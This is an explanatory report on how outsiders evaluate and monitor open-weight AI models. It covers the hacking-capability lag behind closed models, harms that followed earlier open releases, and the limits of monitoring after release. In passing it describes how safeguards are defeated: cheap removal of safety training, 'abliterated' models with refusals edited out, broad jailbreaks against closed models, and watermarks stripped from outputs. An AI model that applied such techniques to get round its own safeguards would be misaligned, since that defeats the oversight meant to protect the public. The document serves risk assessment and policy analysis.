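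The commenter who feared sudden jumps saw a weakness in relying on closed models to stay ahead of open-weight ones. Closed developers might stall, or pause because they were unsure they could control their models, while open-weight models continued to improve. Closed models' lead can also help open-weight models improve. Qwen learned reasoning from a newer closed model, and as closed models get stronger, open-weight models will be able to learn more from them.

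## What advantages do evaluators have over users?

Evaluators can also learn from closed models. If closed models usually gain abilities some months before open-weight models do, people testing a new open-weight model can start from the abilities closed models recently gained, so they have fewer dangers to imagine from scratch.

### How much warning do closed models give?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured this lead in hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave each model 70 short tasks, such as taking apart a compiled program or exploiting a flaw in a website. The easiest needed a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually needed more than ten years of it. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It estimates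 that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

On the short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the network attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the capability lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. These figures are for the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the leaders in hacking. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

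In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before the planned release of its weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the first model to complete it was Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model whose result AISI had published in April. Anyone testing Kimi K3 therefore had three months' notice that an AI model could do this. They had longer notice that a model could do it reliably, since the best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

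Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks and concluded that the gap had "broadly held". *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one of the networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. This difference could easily be due to chance. Neither model completed the hardest network, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved in every completed run.

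Other groups have measured the lag with different tests. Epoch AI keeps a general index of capabilities and tracks hacking separately in *Open-weight models*. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the time from when a public closed model first scored at least as well as an open-weight model on a general index to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

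| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Several abilities, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |

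Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The lag is probably shorter on public tests because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. If so, the public figures understate how much notice evaluators get. The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed. The 64-day figure is the relevant one here because evaluators had that long between seeing the closed model and the release.

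With even two months' notice, evaluators can learn which tests are worth running. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Closed models began solving some of the attacks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed. While every model scores zero, evaluators learn little from an open-weight model's zero. Once a closed model has succeeded, a zero is better evidence of a real gap in capability, and evaluators can study how the closed model solved the attack.

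Closed models' test scores are a better guide to the harms of open-weight models than their record in public use is. Refusals, monitoring and bans deter some of the people who would misuse closed models, so six months without reported harm may only mean that the safeguards worked. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. Price can also change what people do with a model's abilities. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on advertised prices. Nobody can tell from the more expensive model's record what people will do when the same work costs about a forty-fifth as much.

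### What if the lead disappears?

In some areas, closed models have no lead over open-weight ones. Zhang notes that when Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, it had the best results of any model at searching and browsing the web as an agent. Although open-weight models lag by four months on average, evaluators get no advance warning of an ability that appears in an open-weight model first.

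A shrinking lag would be a problem well before it reached zero, because good tests take time to build. AISI started building harder networks after Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in April. When it published a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on three of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for about a month. Studies with human volunteers, who may have to be recruited and trained, could easily take longer than 64 days.

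Predictions that the lag would disappear have so far been premature. Analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap with the US within "weeks". But Raschka puts it 95 days behind when its weights were released, and AISI and CAISI found it far behind in hacking. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests closed developers may widen the gap by training directly on feedback from their users, since they have far more user records than open developers do.

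A commenter on *Thoughts on open source AI* was right to worry that a pause by closed developers would eliminate the advance warning that closed models provide. Suppose open-weight models are five months behind when closed developers stop training new models. If open-weight developers kept their pace, they would catch up in five months, and every new ability after that would appear first in a model that anyone could download.

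They might not keep their pace. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one, explains Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. Developers who rely on distillation would have less to copy as they caught up, so a pause might slow them too. But they could still reach the level where the closed developers stopped, and some might go further with their own methods.

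If closed developers paused only their releases and kept training models privately, their own staff would still get the warning, but most outside evaluators would not. This already happens to some extent, since Raschka points out that laboratories may reach a score in private before any public model does. OpenAI could therefore know better than Moonshot what to look for when testing an open-weight model. Governments can also restrict who gets the warning. Martin reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Britain's AISI has nevertheless published results for Mythos 5 since then.

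### Testing the hard steps

Evaluators can also save effort by looking for the step that an attacker finds hardest. The pandemic example used this reasoning, and ransomware shows how much difference it can make. Suppose a gang wants to lock a company's files and demand money. It has to get into the network, take over an administrator's account, reach the backups, lock the files before anybody notices, and collect the ransom. Say it has a 90% chance of success at each of four steps but only a 1% chance of taking over the administrator's account. Its chance of completing the attack is

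0.9^4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.7%

If a model made the four easier steps certain, the gang's overall chance of success would rise only to 1%, but if it raised the chance of completing the hard step to 50%, the overall chance would rise to about 33%. An evaluator who tests the hard step therefore learns most of what matters, without listing the companies the gang might attack or the ways it might get in. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the others, which is rarely quite true, but the hardest step would still limit the overall chance of success.

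*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends asking which bottleneck a model removes or weakens, how this changes the speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise involved, and which human and physical obstacles remain. The bottleneck varies by tier of attacker, but Zhang found that evaluators often don't state their assumptions about the attacker. Zhang proposes that they write these down before testing, as medical researchers register the plan of a trial. Otherwise, they could decide after seeing a worrying result that the attacker it implies was unrealistic.

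Some existing tests focus on a hard step. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards taking control of the program. Kimi K3 did not achieve full control with any of them, while the most capable closed models achieved it with 20 on average. At least with the methods that UK AISI and CAISI used, Kimi K3 would have been little help in any plot that depended on this step, whoever the victim was.

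An attacker may find a way around the bottleneck that an evaluator tests. For example, discovering an unknown flaw in a browser seems a good candidate for a bottleneck, because few people can do it. But the makers of Firefox publish the code of a security fix before the corrected version reaches users, and the fix can reveal where the flaw is. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A test of the model's ability to discover new flaws would have missed this route.

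Evaluators can reduce this risk by asking experts to plan an attack as a whole, and by stating in advance how they expect an attack to happen. Stephen Casper and others stated their expectations for terrorism in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Harvard's Belfer Center, October 2026), which ends with nine falsifiable predictions. If the first such attack takes a route that none of these predictions describes, that will be evidence about how well experts can name bottlenecks.

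Many harms have no hard step. Writing a fraudulent message, flattering a lonely person and posting a false rumour were already easy, but a language model can do them in greater volume. A gang that once needed a hundred people to keep up a hundred conversations may now need only a few, and millions of people may come to depend on a chatbot without any one conversation looking alarming. An evaluator could treat labour as the bottleneck in fraud and measure the cost of each conversation. But as that cost falls, there is no clear point at which the model becomes dangerous, as there is when it first manages a step that amateurs cannot. It is hard to name any step to test for dependence on a chatbot.

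Focusing on bottlenecks works best for severe harms that require a long series of difficult steps. These harms also matter most for a release decision.

### How much do outside evaluators get?

The developer's own evaluators have resources that few users can match. They can retrain the model with the system that produced it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They also know what was in the training data, so they can tell which dangerous subjects were filtered out and which test questions the model may have memorised, while users who download the model usually have to guess. The developer can also hire virologists or security experts, or run a bounty programme.

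Outside evaluators get much less of this. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a selection of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot was hosting it before the release. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability used only ExploitBench and was less certain than the estimates for other models. They tested the closed US models more widely, and with safeguards turned off. Z.AI's security partners had two weeks with GLM-5.3 before the weights came out, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough for automated tests, but probably too short to retrain the model several times and learn from the results.

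Outsiders can do far more after the release. For *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular ran GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters, on its own machines and gave it three sets of tests, one of which involved looking for flaws in real software. Anyone with the hardware can do the same without the developer's permission. This is an advantage of open weights, but by then the findings can only influence the next release.

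Refusals can also keep outsiders from studying the closed models that are supposed to provide the warning. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes how the nonprofit SaferAI tried to compare GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks, but Claude refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish that part of the test. Government institutes get versions without these safeguards, so they can anticipate more than a nonprofit can.

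Not every developer has computing power to spare. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. In such a case, the users together may have more computing power than the developer could devote to testing.

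### Do users have the same agents?

AI agents weaken the argument that users have an advantage because they outnumber evaluators, since a team of 50 can now run thousands of searches at once. The amount each side spends then matters more than the number of people it has. Suppose a developer spends $1 million on agents that look for harmful uses, and 1,000 serious users each spend $1,000 a month doing the same. After a month, both sides have spent the same amount. But the developer has to stop and decide whether to release the model, while the users can continue, and after a year they will have spent twelve times as much as the developer.

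Spending is also an imperfect measure, because agents built on one model tend to share its blind spots, like the fuzzers that Böhme and Falk studied. Users also work in the real world, while safe tests, as CSIS points out, cannot fully reproduce an advanced laboratory or a military system. AISI's test networks, for example, had no human defenders. These differences can lead a test to understate the danger, but they can also lead it to overstate the danger, since a model that succeeds in a simulation may fail against a company that is watching for attacks.

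Evaluators can have better agents than users, at least for a while. Developers of closed models can use their strongest ones without restrictions, and may share them with government institutes. The public gets them with safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. Determined users can get round some of these barriers. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But developers can block such jailbreaks once they know about them.

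Malicious users who want to run agents privately, without refusals or monitoring, have to use open-weight ones. At hacking, these are about 4 to 7 months behind the agents available to the best-equipped evaluators, but the Firefox attacks showed that they are already useful. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027. Users will then be able to probe any model published this year with agents that strong. An evaluator who has such agents now can do some of that probing before the release, if the developer shares the agents and allows enough time.

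## Which harms followed earlier open releases, and had anyone foreseen them?

Developers have been publishing the weights of capable models since at least 2019, long enough to compare some early fears with what happened. For each harm, we need to judge separately whether anyone had described that kind of harm in writing beforehand and whether anyone had foreseen its scale.

### GPT-2 and the flood of fake text

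In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but did not publish its weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes this decision to the risk that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI also allowed for "other applications we can't yet anticipate", but this category named no specific use that testers could try.

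OpenAI immediately released a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth the size of the full model, then larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among academics working on language as largely negative. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some researchers called the decision to hold back the full model a smart precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt.

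During the nine months, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse by watching websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation and organising hate movements (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage, and found no direct misuse.

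GPT-2 could do some of what OpenAI feared. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, fine-tuned it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half its attempts were reasonable, so a propagandist would have needed somebody to sort through them. Solaiman and colleagues, writing three years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, expected the danger to grow once somebody built an easy service for producing text in bulk, but could not say when that would happen.

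Delaying GPT-2's release probably did little to prevent a flood of generated text. Students at two universities reproduced the model during 2019, and one group published its version, partly to show that it could be done.

Forum monitoring was also a poor way to find a person working alone. In late October 2019, shortly before the full release of GPT-2, a student named Weiss used the smallest version to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* reports that his program submitted 1,001 comments to a US government website over four days, more than half of the 1,810 that the site received. Weiss then withdrew them. When he asked 108 people to tell fake comments from real ones, they classified the fakes correctly 49.6% of the time, no better than chance.

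Weiss took care that this experiment did no damage. It also shows why it is hard to judge how much harm a model adds. Two years earlier, in 2017, the US communications regulator received 22 million comments on its internet rules, and about 96% came from simple programs that swapped one phrase for another. Flooding a public consultation therefore did not require GPT-2. But researchers could later identify the automated comments by their repeated phrases, and GPT-2's comments had no such pattern.

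OpenAI had therefore named roughly the right kind of harm. Its list mentioned social media but not public consultations, though a test of one would have been informative about the other. OpenAI seems to have overestimated the scale of the harm, although it never gave a figure. When it published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

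### Image models and sexual deepfakes

In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. The model card listed as misuses impersonating people without their consent and sexual content without the consent of the people who might see it. Neither entry mentioned sexual images of real people, although anyone who read both could have inferred the danger.

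The risk of deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos of identifiable people, was already known. News organisations had been reporting on them since 2017. Before OpenAI introduced its closed image model DALL·E 2 in April 2022, it removed the most explicit pictures from the training data and took steps to stop the model from making realistic faces of real people. Stability AI's evaluators could easily have thought to test for the same problem.

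Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Civitai, a site where people share modified image models, for models tagged "Celebrity". The tag almost always meant that the maker had trained the model to produce realistic images of a particular person. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened and three months after Stable Diffusion's release. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with a total of 14.9 million downloads.

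In a separate sample from Civitai and Hugging Face, Hawkins and colleagues identified 2,083 deepfake derivatives by hand, and 96% of them depicted women. The targets were not all famous, and one person tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These are counts of tools, not of victims or images. A derivative that imitates an actor's face may produce ordinary portraits, and only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" derivatives had the tag "sexy". But Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people, so makers have a reason to hide a sexual purpose. People also share derivatives in private groups, and no one can count the pictures they make on their own computers. Hawkins and colleagues call their results "likely just the tip of the iceberg".

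The growth depended partly on a technique that became popular after Stable Diffusion came out. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, which takes much less computing power than retraining the whole model. Four-fifths of the "Celebrity" derivatives had a LoRA tag. Researchers had invented the method for language models in 2021, so testers could have used it in 2022, but hardly anybody was using it on image models yet. Testers who retrained the whole model might have found that it could produce deepfakes without learning how easily thousands of hobbyists would be able to make it do so.

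The 2,804 people who uploaded "Celebrity" derivatives received only about $1,500 in total tips through Civitai. One person uploaded 975 derivatives, while about half uploaded only one. An evaluator who assumed that abuse on this scale required a profitable business would have greatly underestimated its extent.

Deepfakes were much easier to forecast for the open-weight image model Flux than they had been for Stable Diffusion. When Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, there were already two years of uploads to Civitai to count. The monthly number of new deepfake derivatives jumped after the release, and by December, 44% of the new LoRA add-ons for Flux in the sample targeted identifiable people. Hawkins and colleagues think that Flux's quality and the ease of customising it were responsible.

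### Child abuse imagery

Stable Diffusion's licence forbade people to use it to exploit or harm minors. The clause didn't specify generating sexual images of children, and was too broad to guide testing well. The law made testing harder still, because producing such images is a crime even when the purpose is to test a model. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that the British government has announced plans to let designated authorities test models for this ability.

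The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child abuse imagery online and has it removed. According to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), IWF analysts first saw AI-generated abuse images in spring 2023, well under a year after Stable Diffusion's release, and the charity published a study of one dark web forum that October. The Decoder reports that analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images there in one month, examined 11,108 of them, and judged 2,978 to be criminal.

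The IWF has since acted on a rising number of reports of realistic AI-generated abuse imagery, from 42 in 2023 to 193 in 2024 and 491 in 2025. One report can contain many files. The 2025 reports yielded 8,029 images and videos, which is 14% more than the year before according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

The IWF found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, while its count of still images fell from about 7,000 to 4,586. Its analysts say several open-weight video models came out in 2025 and quickly became popular with offenders, who may have switched from images to videos. The analysts classed 65% of the videos in the most severe legal category.

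Developers of those video models had more warning than Stability AI. The IWF had already documented the misuse of image models, and it saw the first realistic AI-generated videos in 2024. But even someone who expected video abuse to grow probably wouldn't have forecast a rise from 13 to 3,443 videos in a year.

The size of the rise is also uncertain. The IWF says its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It calls its evidence only "a partial view" and says the true amount is likely to be much greater (Euronews, 2026). But AI images still made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

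Open weights are an important part of the cause. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse imagery. An offender can run one at home, where no company can notice or refuse the request. But closed models have caused similar harm. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, let users make sexually explicit images of women and minors. In December, the detection company Copyleaks estimated that Grok was producing about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute. Keeping the weights private gave xAI the power to stop this, but did not ensure that it would foresee the problem or act in time.

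The IWF also describes a less direct harm, in which some offenders claim that genuine photographs of abuse came from an AI model and do not show a real child. The claim is believable only because such models exist, and it could let a guilty person escape conviction. Legal scholars had described the general effect in 2018, calling it the "liar's dividend", but Stable Diffusion's model card did not mention it. If a harm counts as named only when the people responsible for the release have the warning in front of them, this may be the clearest failure to name a harm among these cases. Testing the model's output would not have found it either, because the offender does not need to use a model.

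### Language models without safeguards

Developers had clear warning that people would remove the safeguards from open-weight language models. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. By October, researchers had undone the safety training of one version for less than $200 while keeping its general performance. *Public Safety*, a section of a 2024 report by the US government agency NTIA, cites their work.

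In the late 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. "Abliterated" usually means that someone has removed a model's refusals by editing its weights. Finding these derivatives took no investigation, because their makers advertise what they have done.

The figure is only a rough measure. A search by name can include several copies or sizes of the same model, and it misses any derivative whose name doesn't contain the search term. The number of derivatives is also a poor guide to how many people use them, because one popular model may have more users than a thousand obscure ones.

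An uncensored language model is weaker evidence of harm than a derivative built to imitate a particular woman's face. The derivative already has a likely victim, while the language model may go to a novelist, a security researcher or somebody tired of being refused. Casper and colleagues also mention derivatives that people fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. These are closer to evidence of harmful intent, though somebody still has to use them before they hurt anyone.

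A few cases of actual use by criminals, spies and armed forces have come to light:

- NTIA reports that Llama 2 may have helped attackers download employees' login credentials.
- In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions belonging to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. Meta's terms prohibited military use.
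- In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software that asked an open-weight Qwen model to write its commands. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russian military intelligence.

None of these harms would have surprised someone who had followed the policy debate closely. Meta had banned military use, so it must have considered it. NTIA's 2024 report listed phishing, automated malware and attacks on other AI models among the risks of open weights. It is harder to establish whether the models added much to these harms. NTIA considered the added risk in hacking unclear, because attackers had been getting better tools for years and some would see no reason to change their methods. A question-answering system is also far from being a weapon, and the researchers could have built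 theirs on another model.

The Ukrainian case shows how much detecting the use of AI depends on luck. The malware contacted a copy of Qwen on Hugging Face's servers, and investigators could find the model's name in the malware's code. If the hackers had used a private copy to write the same commands in advance, the finished program might have contained no sign of AI.

### Fears that have not come true

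The most serious fears about open-weight models concern weapons that could kill many people. In 2024 NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Newer models are much more capable, but the Belfer Center's October 2026 paper on AI-enabled terrorism still treats the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack as a future event. However, attackers have consulted AI models while planning smaller acts of violence.

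How reassuring this is depends on whether anybody would have noticed the harm. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals are misusing a model in a certain way, and that monitoring would detect the misuse 90% of the time. If monitoring finds nothing, the probability of misuse falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If monitoring would detect it only 20% of the time, the same lack of evidence lowers the probability only slightly, to about 44%.

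A large chemical attack is hard to hide, so the absence of reports of one is good evidence that none has happened. It is weaker evidence that nobody is preparing one, and weaker still that none will happen in the future. If the chance of such an attack were 10% a year, there would be a 73% chance of getting through three years without one.

The problem is worse with disinformation, because the more successful it is, the harder it is to detect. Weiss's comments looked human, as a real propagandist would want theirs to. Solaiman and colleagues thought that governments and other well-resourced groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, and also the hardest to observe. They knew that several governments had experimented with language models. Their monitoring therefore gave reasonable evidence that amateurs were not causing a flood of fake text, but little evidence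 about what professionals were doing.

For open-weight models, researchers can count downloads, derivatives, seized images and finished attacks, but these are only rough measures of total misuse.

### How far to trust the record

In these cases, developers and outside experts were fairly good at naming kinds of harm in advance but poor at forecasting their scale. However, the cases are few, and the way they came to notice biases the sample towards this conclusion.

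People count the harms they are already worried about. The IWF could measure AI-generated abuse imagery because it had spent years looking for the older kind, and Hawkins and colleagues could search for deepfakes because the word existed. No charity tracks a harm that nobody has named, and researchers have no tag to search for. If open-weight models have caused such harms, they are probably missing from the list, which makes the evaluators look better at naming harms in advance than they are.

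Choosing cases after the fact can also distort judgements about how well experts predict the scale of harm. Researchers study sexual deepfakes because they became common. Dozens of other feared misuses may have stayed rare, and including them all might show that experts usually overestimate harm, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-2. A fair test would take every misuse that developers listed before release and check later how common each one became.

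Hindsight also makes vague warnings look better. "Impersonation" on a 2022 model card seems prophetic now, but a reader at the time could have pictured fake politicians as easily as fake pornography. Foreseeing a harm is useful only if it changes the decision to release. Stability AI had named impersonation and published the weights anyway, relying on its licence to discourage misuse.

The harms are difficult to attribute to any single release. Deepfakes increased after Stable Diffusion, then LoRA, then Flux, with Civitai distributing the results, and some offenders would have used closed services or ordinary photo-editing software instead. The judgements in this table therefore cover whether people anticipated the harms, not how much harm each model added.

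| Case | Kind of harm foreseen? | Scale foreseen? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and fake text | Yes, by OpenAI | No, apparently overestimated |
| Image models and sexual deepfakes | Yes, though the model card was vague | Not for Stable Diffusion, but Flux's developer had two years of uploads to go on |
| Image and video models and child abuse imagery | Only broadly in 2022, clearly by 2025 | No, and the true total is unknown |
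| Real evidence dismissed as AI-made | By outside experts, but not on the model card | Unknown |
| Language models without safeguards | Yes, by outside researchers | Unclear, since derivatives do not measure harm |
| Criminal and military use of language models | Yes, in broad terms | Too few known cases to judge |
| Major chemical, biological or cyber terrorism | Yes | No such attack so far |

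## What can monitoring see after release?

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended in 2024 that the US government watch powerful open-weight models for signs of risk but not restrict them yet. This advice depends on someone being able to find out what people do with a model after downloading it. The developer usually can't, and Tse and colleagues call the monitoring of open-weight models "methodologically underdeveloped", but other people can each see part of what happens.

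### Companies that run models for others

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people pay a hosting company to run one for them. The company can record prompts and answers, look for patterns of abuse, and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Tse and colleagues regard these companies and the sites that distribute models as the main places where anyone can still check users' identities or monitor what they do.

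According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, the host Together AI says its monthly traffic grew from about 30 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to over 400 trillion in nine months. Another host, Fireworks, claims to process more than 40 trillion tokens a day, or about 1,200 trillion a month. Fireworks also says that over 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data, so it can observe derivatives that their makers may never publish.

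Hosts can notice changes quickly too. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026) tracks the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on a service that passes requests to many models. The model became available there on 16 June, and its daily traffic grew about 50-fold by the end of the month. An evaluator with this data would have known within two weeks that the model was worth re-examining.

Nobody knows what share of all use passes through hosts, because nobody counts the tokens people generate on their own machines. The hosts' customers are also a biased sample of users. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service similar to Vercel's. Among the ten most used open-weight models each month, Meta's Llama models had 37.4% of traffic in January 2025 and none a year later. Yet people had downloaded Llama models 476 million times by March 2026, and a separate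 scan found that Llama was the most common family on privately run servers. Anyone who looked only at OpenRouter would have thought that Llama had almost disappeared. Criminals have an extra reason to avoid hosts, so finding no misuse on a host is only weak evidence that criminals aren't using a model.

### Public repositories

People who publish derivatives usually want others to find them, so published derivatives are easy to study. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest repository, has over 3 million models and 18 million users. Nvidia has agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion, and Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises to keep it open to every model builder.

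Download counts are the usual measure of how far a model has spread, but they measure use poorly. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that fetches a large model once and runs it on a thousand machines adds one. The totals are also uncertain. For about 1,500 leading language models, Lambert and Brand give both "over 3 billion" downloads and 2.04 billion between November 2023 and March 2026. The difference may arise because they removed abnormal spikes from part of the data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, which go back to June 2020 and are more precise because they leave out duplicates.

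Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot. The models most likely to help someone cause severe harm are large, so even a sharp rise in their use might barely change total downloads.

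Researchers can also test the models that people share in repositories. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) analysed 8,608 repositories of models with altered safeguards and tested 20 of the models with unsafe requests, such as requests for election disinformation or criminal instructions. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and modified models did so substantially more often. Testing models provides better evidence than counting those with "uncensored" in their names, although the 20 tested are only about 0.2% of the collection.

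Researchers searching a repository depend on what uploaders write. Lambert and Brand identify a derivative by a tag that names its parent model, which an uploader can leave out by accident or on purpose. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads, but still found a burst of spam in June 2024. Licences are also unreliable. Tse and colleagues report that the original model's restrictions on use often fail to carry over to uploaded derivatives. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, analysed 1.7 million model licences on Hugging Face and concluded that developers urgently need tools to track whether users obey such restrictions.

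### Tracing a derivative to its source

If an uploader doesn't name the parent model, researchers can try to identify it from the derivative itself. For example, they can look for a watermark the developer hid in the weights before release, such as an unusual response to a secret prompt or a faint pattern in the numbers. Casper and colleagues report that compressing, fine-tuning or merging a model can make current watermarks undetectable. Some watermarks depend on the software that generates the text, and a user can switch those off.

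Another approach, heritage inference, needs no preparation by the developer. Researchers compare the weights of two models and calculate whether they are too similar to have come from separate training. Comparing one pair takes little computation, but comparing every pair among the 3 million models on Hugging Face would take about 4.5 trillion comparisons. Comparing them only with the 1,500 leading models would take 4.5 billion, and researchers could skip many of those because the models differ in size or design. Existing methods also work less well on merged models, which are built from several others, and on models trained on another model's output, whose weights may not resemble that model's at all.

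At this scale, even a small error rate produces many false matches. Suppose 30,000 of the 3 million models descend from one with a newly discovered flaw, and a test of descent is right 99% of the time. The test would correctly flag 29,700 descendants and wrongly flag 29,700 other models. If Hugging Face deleted every flagged model, half of the deleted models would not be descendants of the flawed model.

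Developers may one day be able to prove cryptographically how they trained a model. This still takes far too much computation for large models, and a person who made a derivative for criminal purposes would have no reason to provide such a proof.

Investigators can also look for watermarks in text, images or videos to see whether an AI model produced them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) warns that fairly simple editing can remove or forge these marks. A company that runs a closed model can add a mark to everything the model produces, but a person running an open-weight model can leave it out, so an unmarked image could still have come from an open-weight model.

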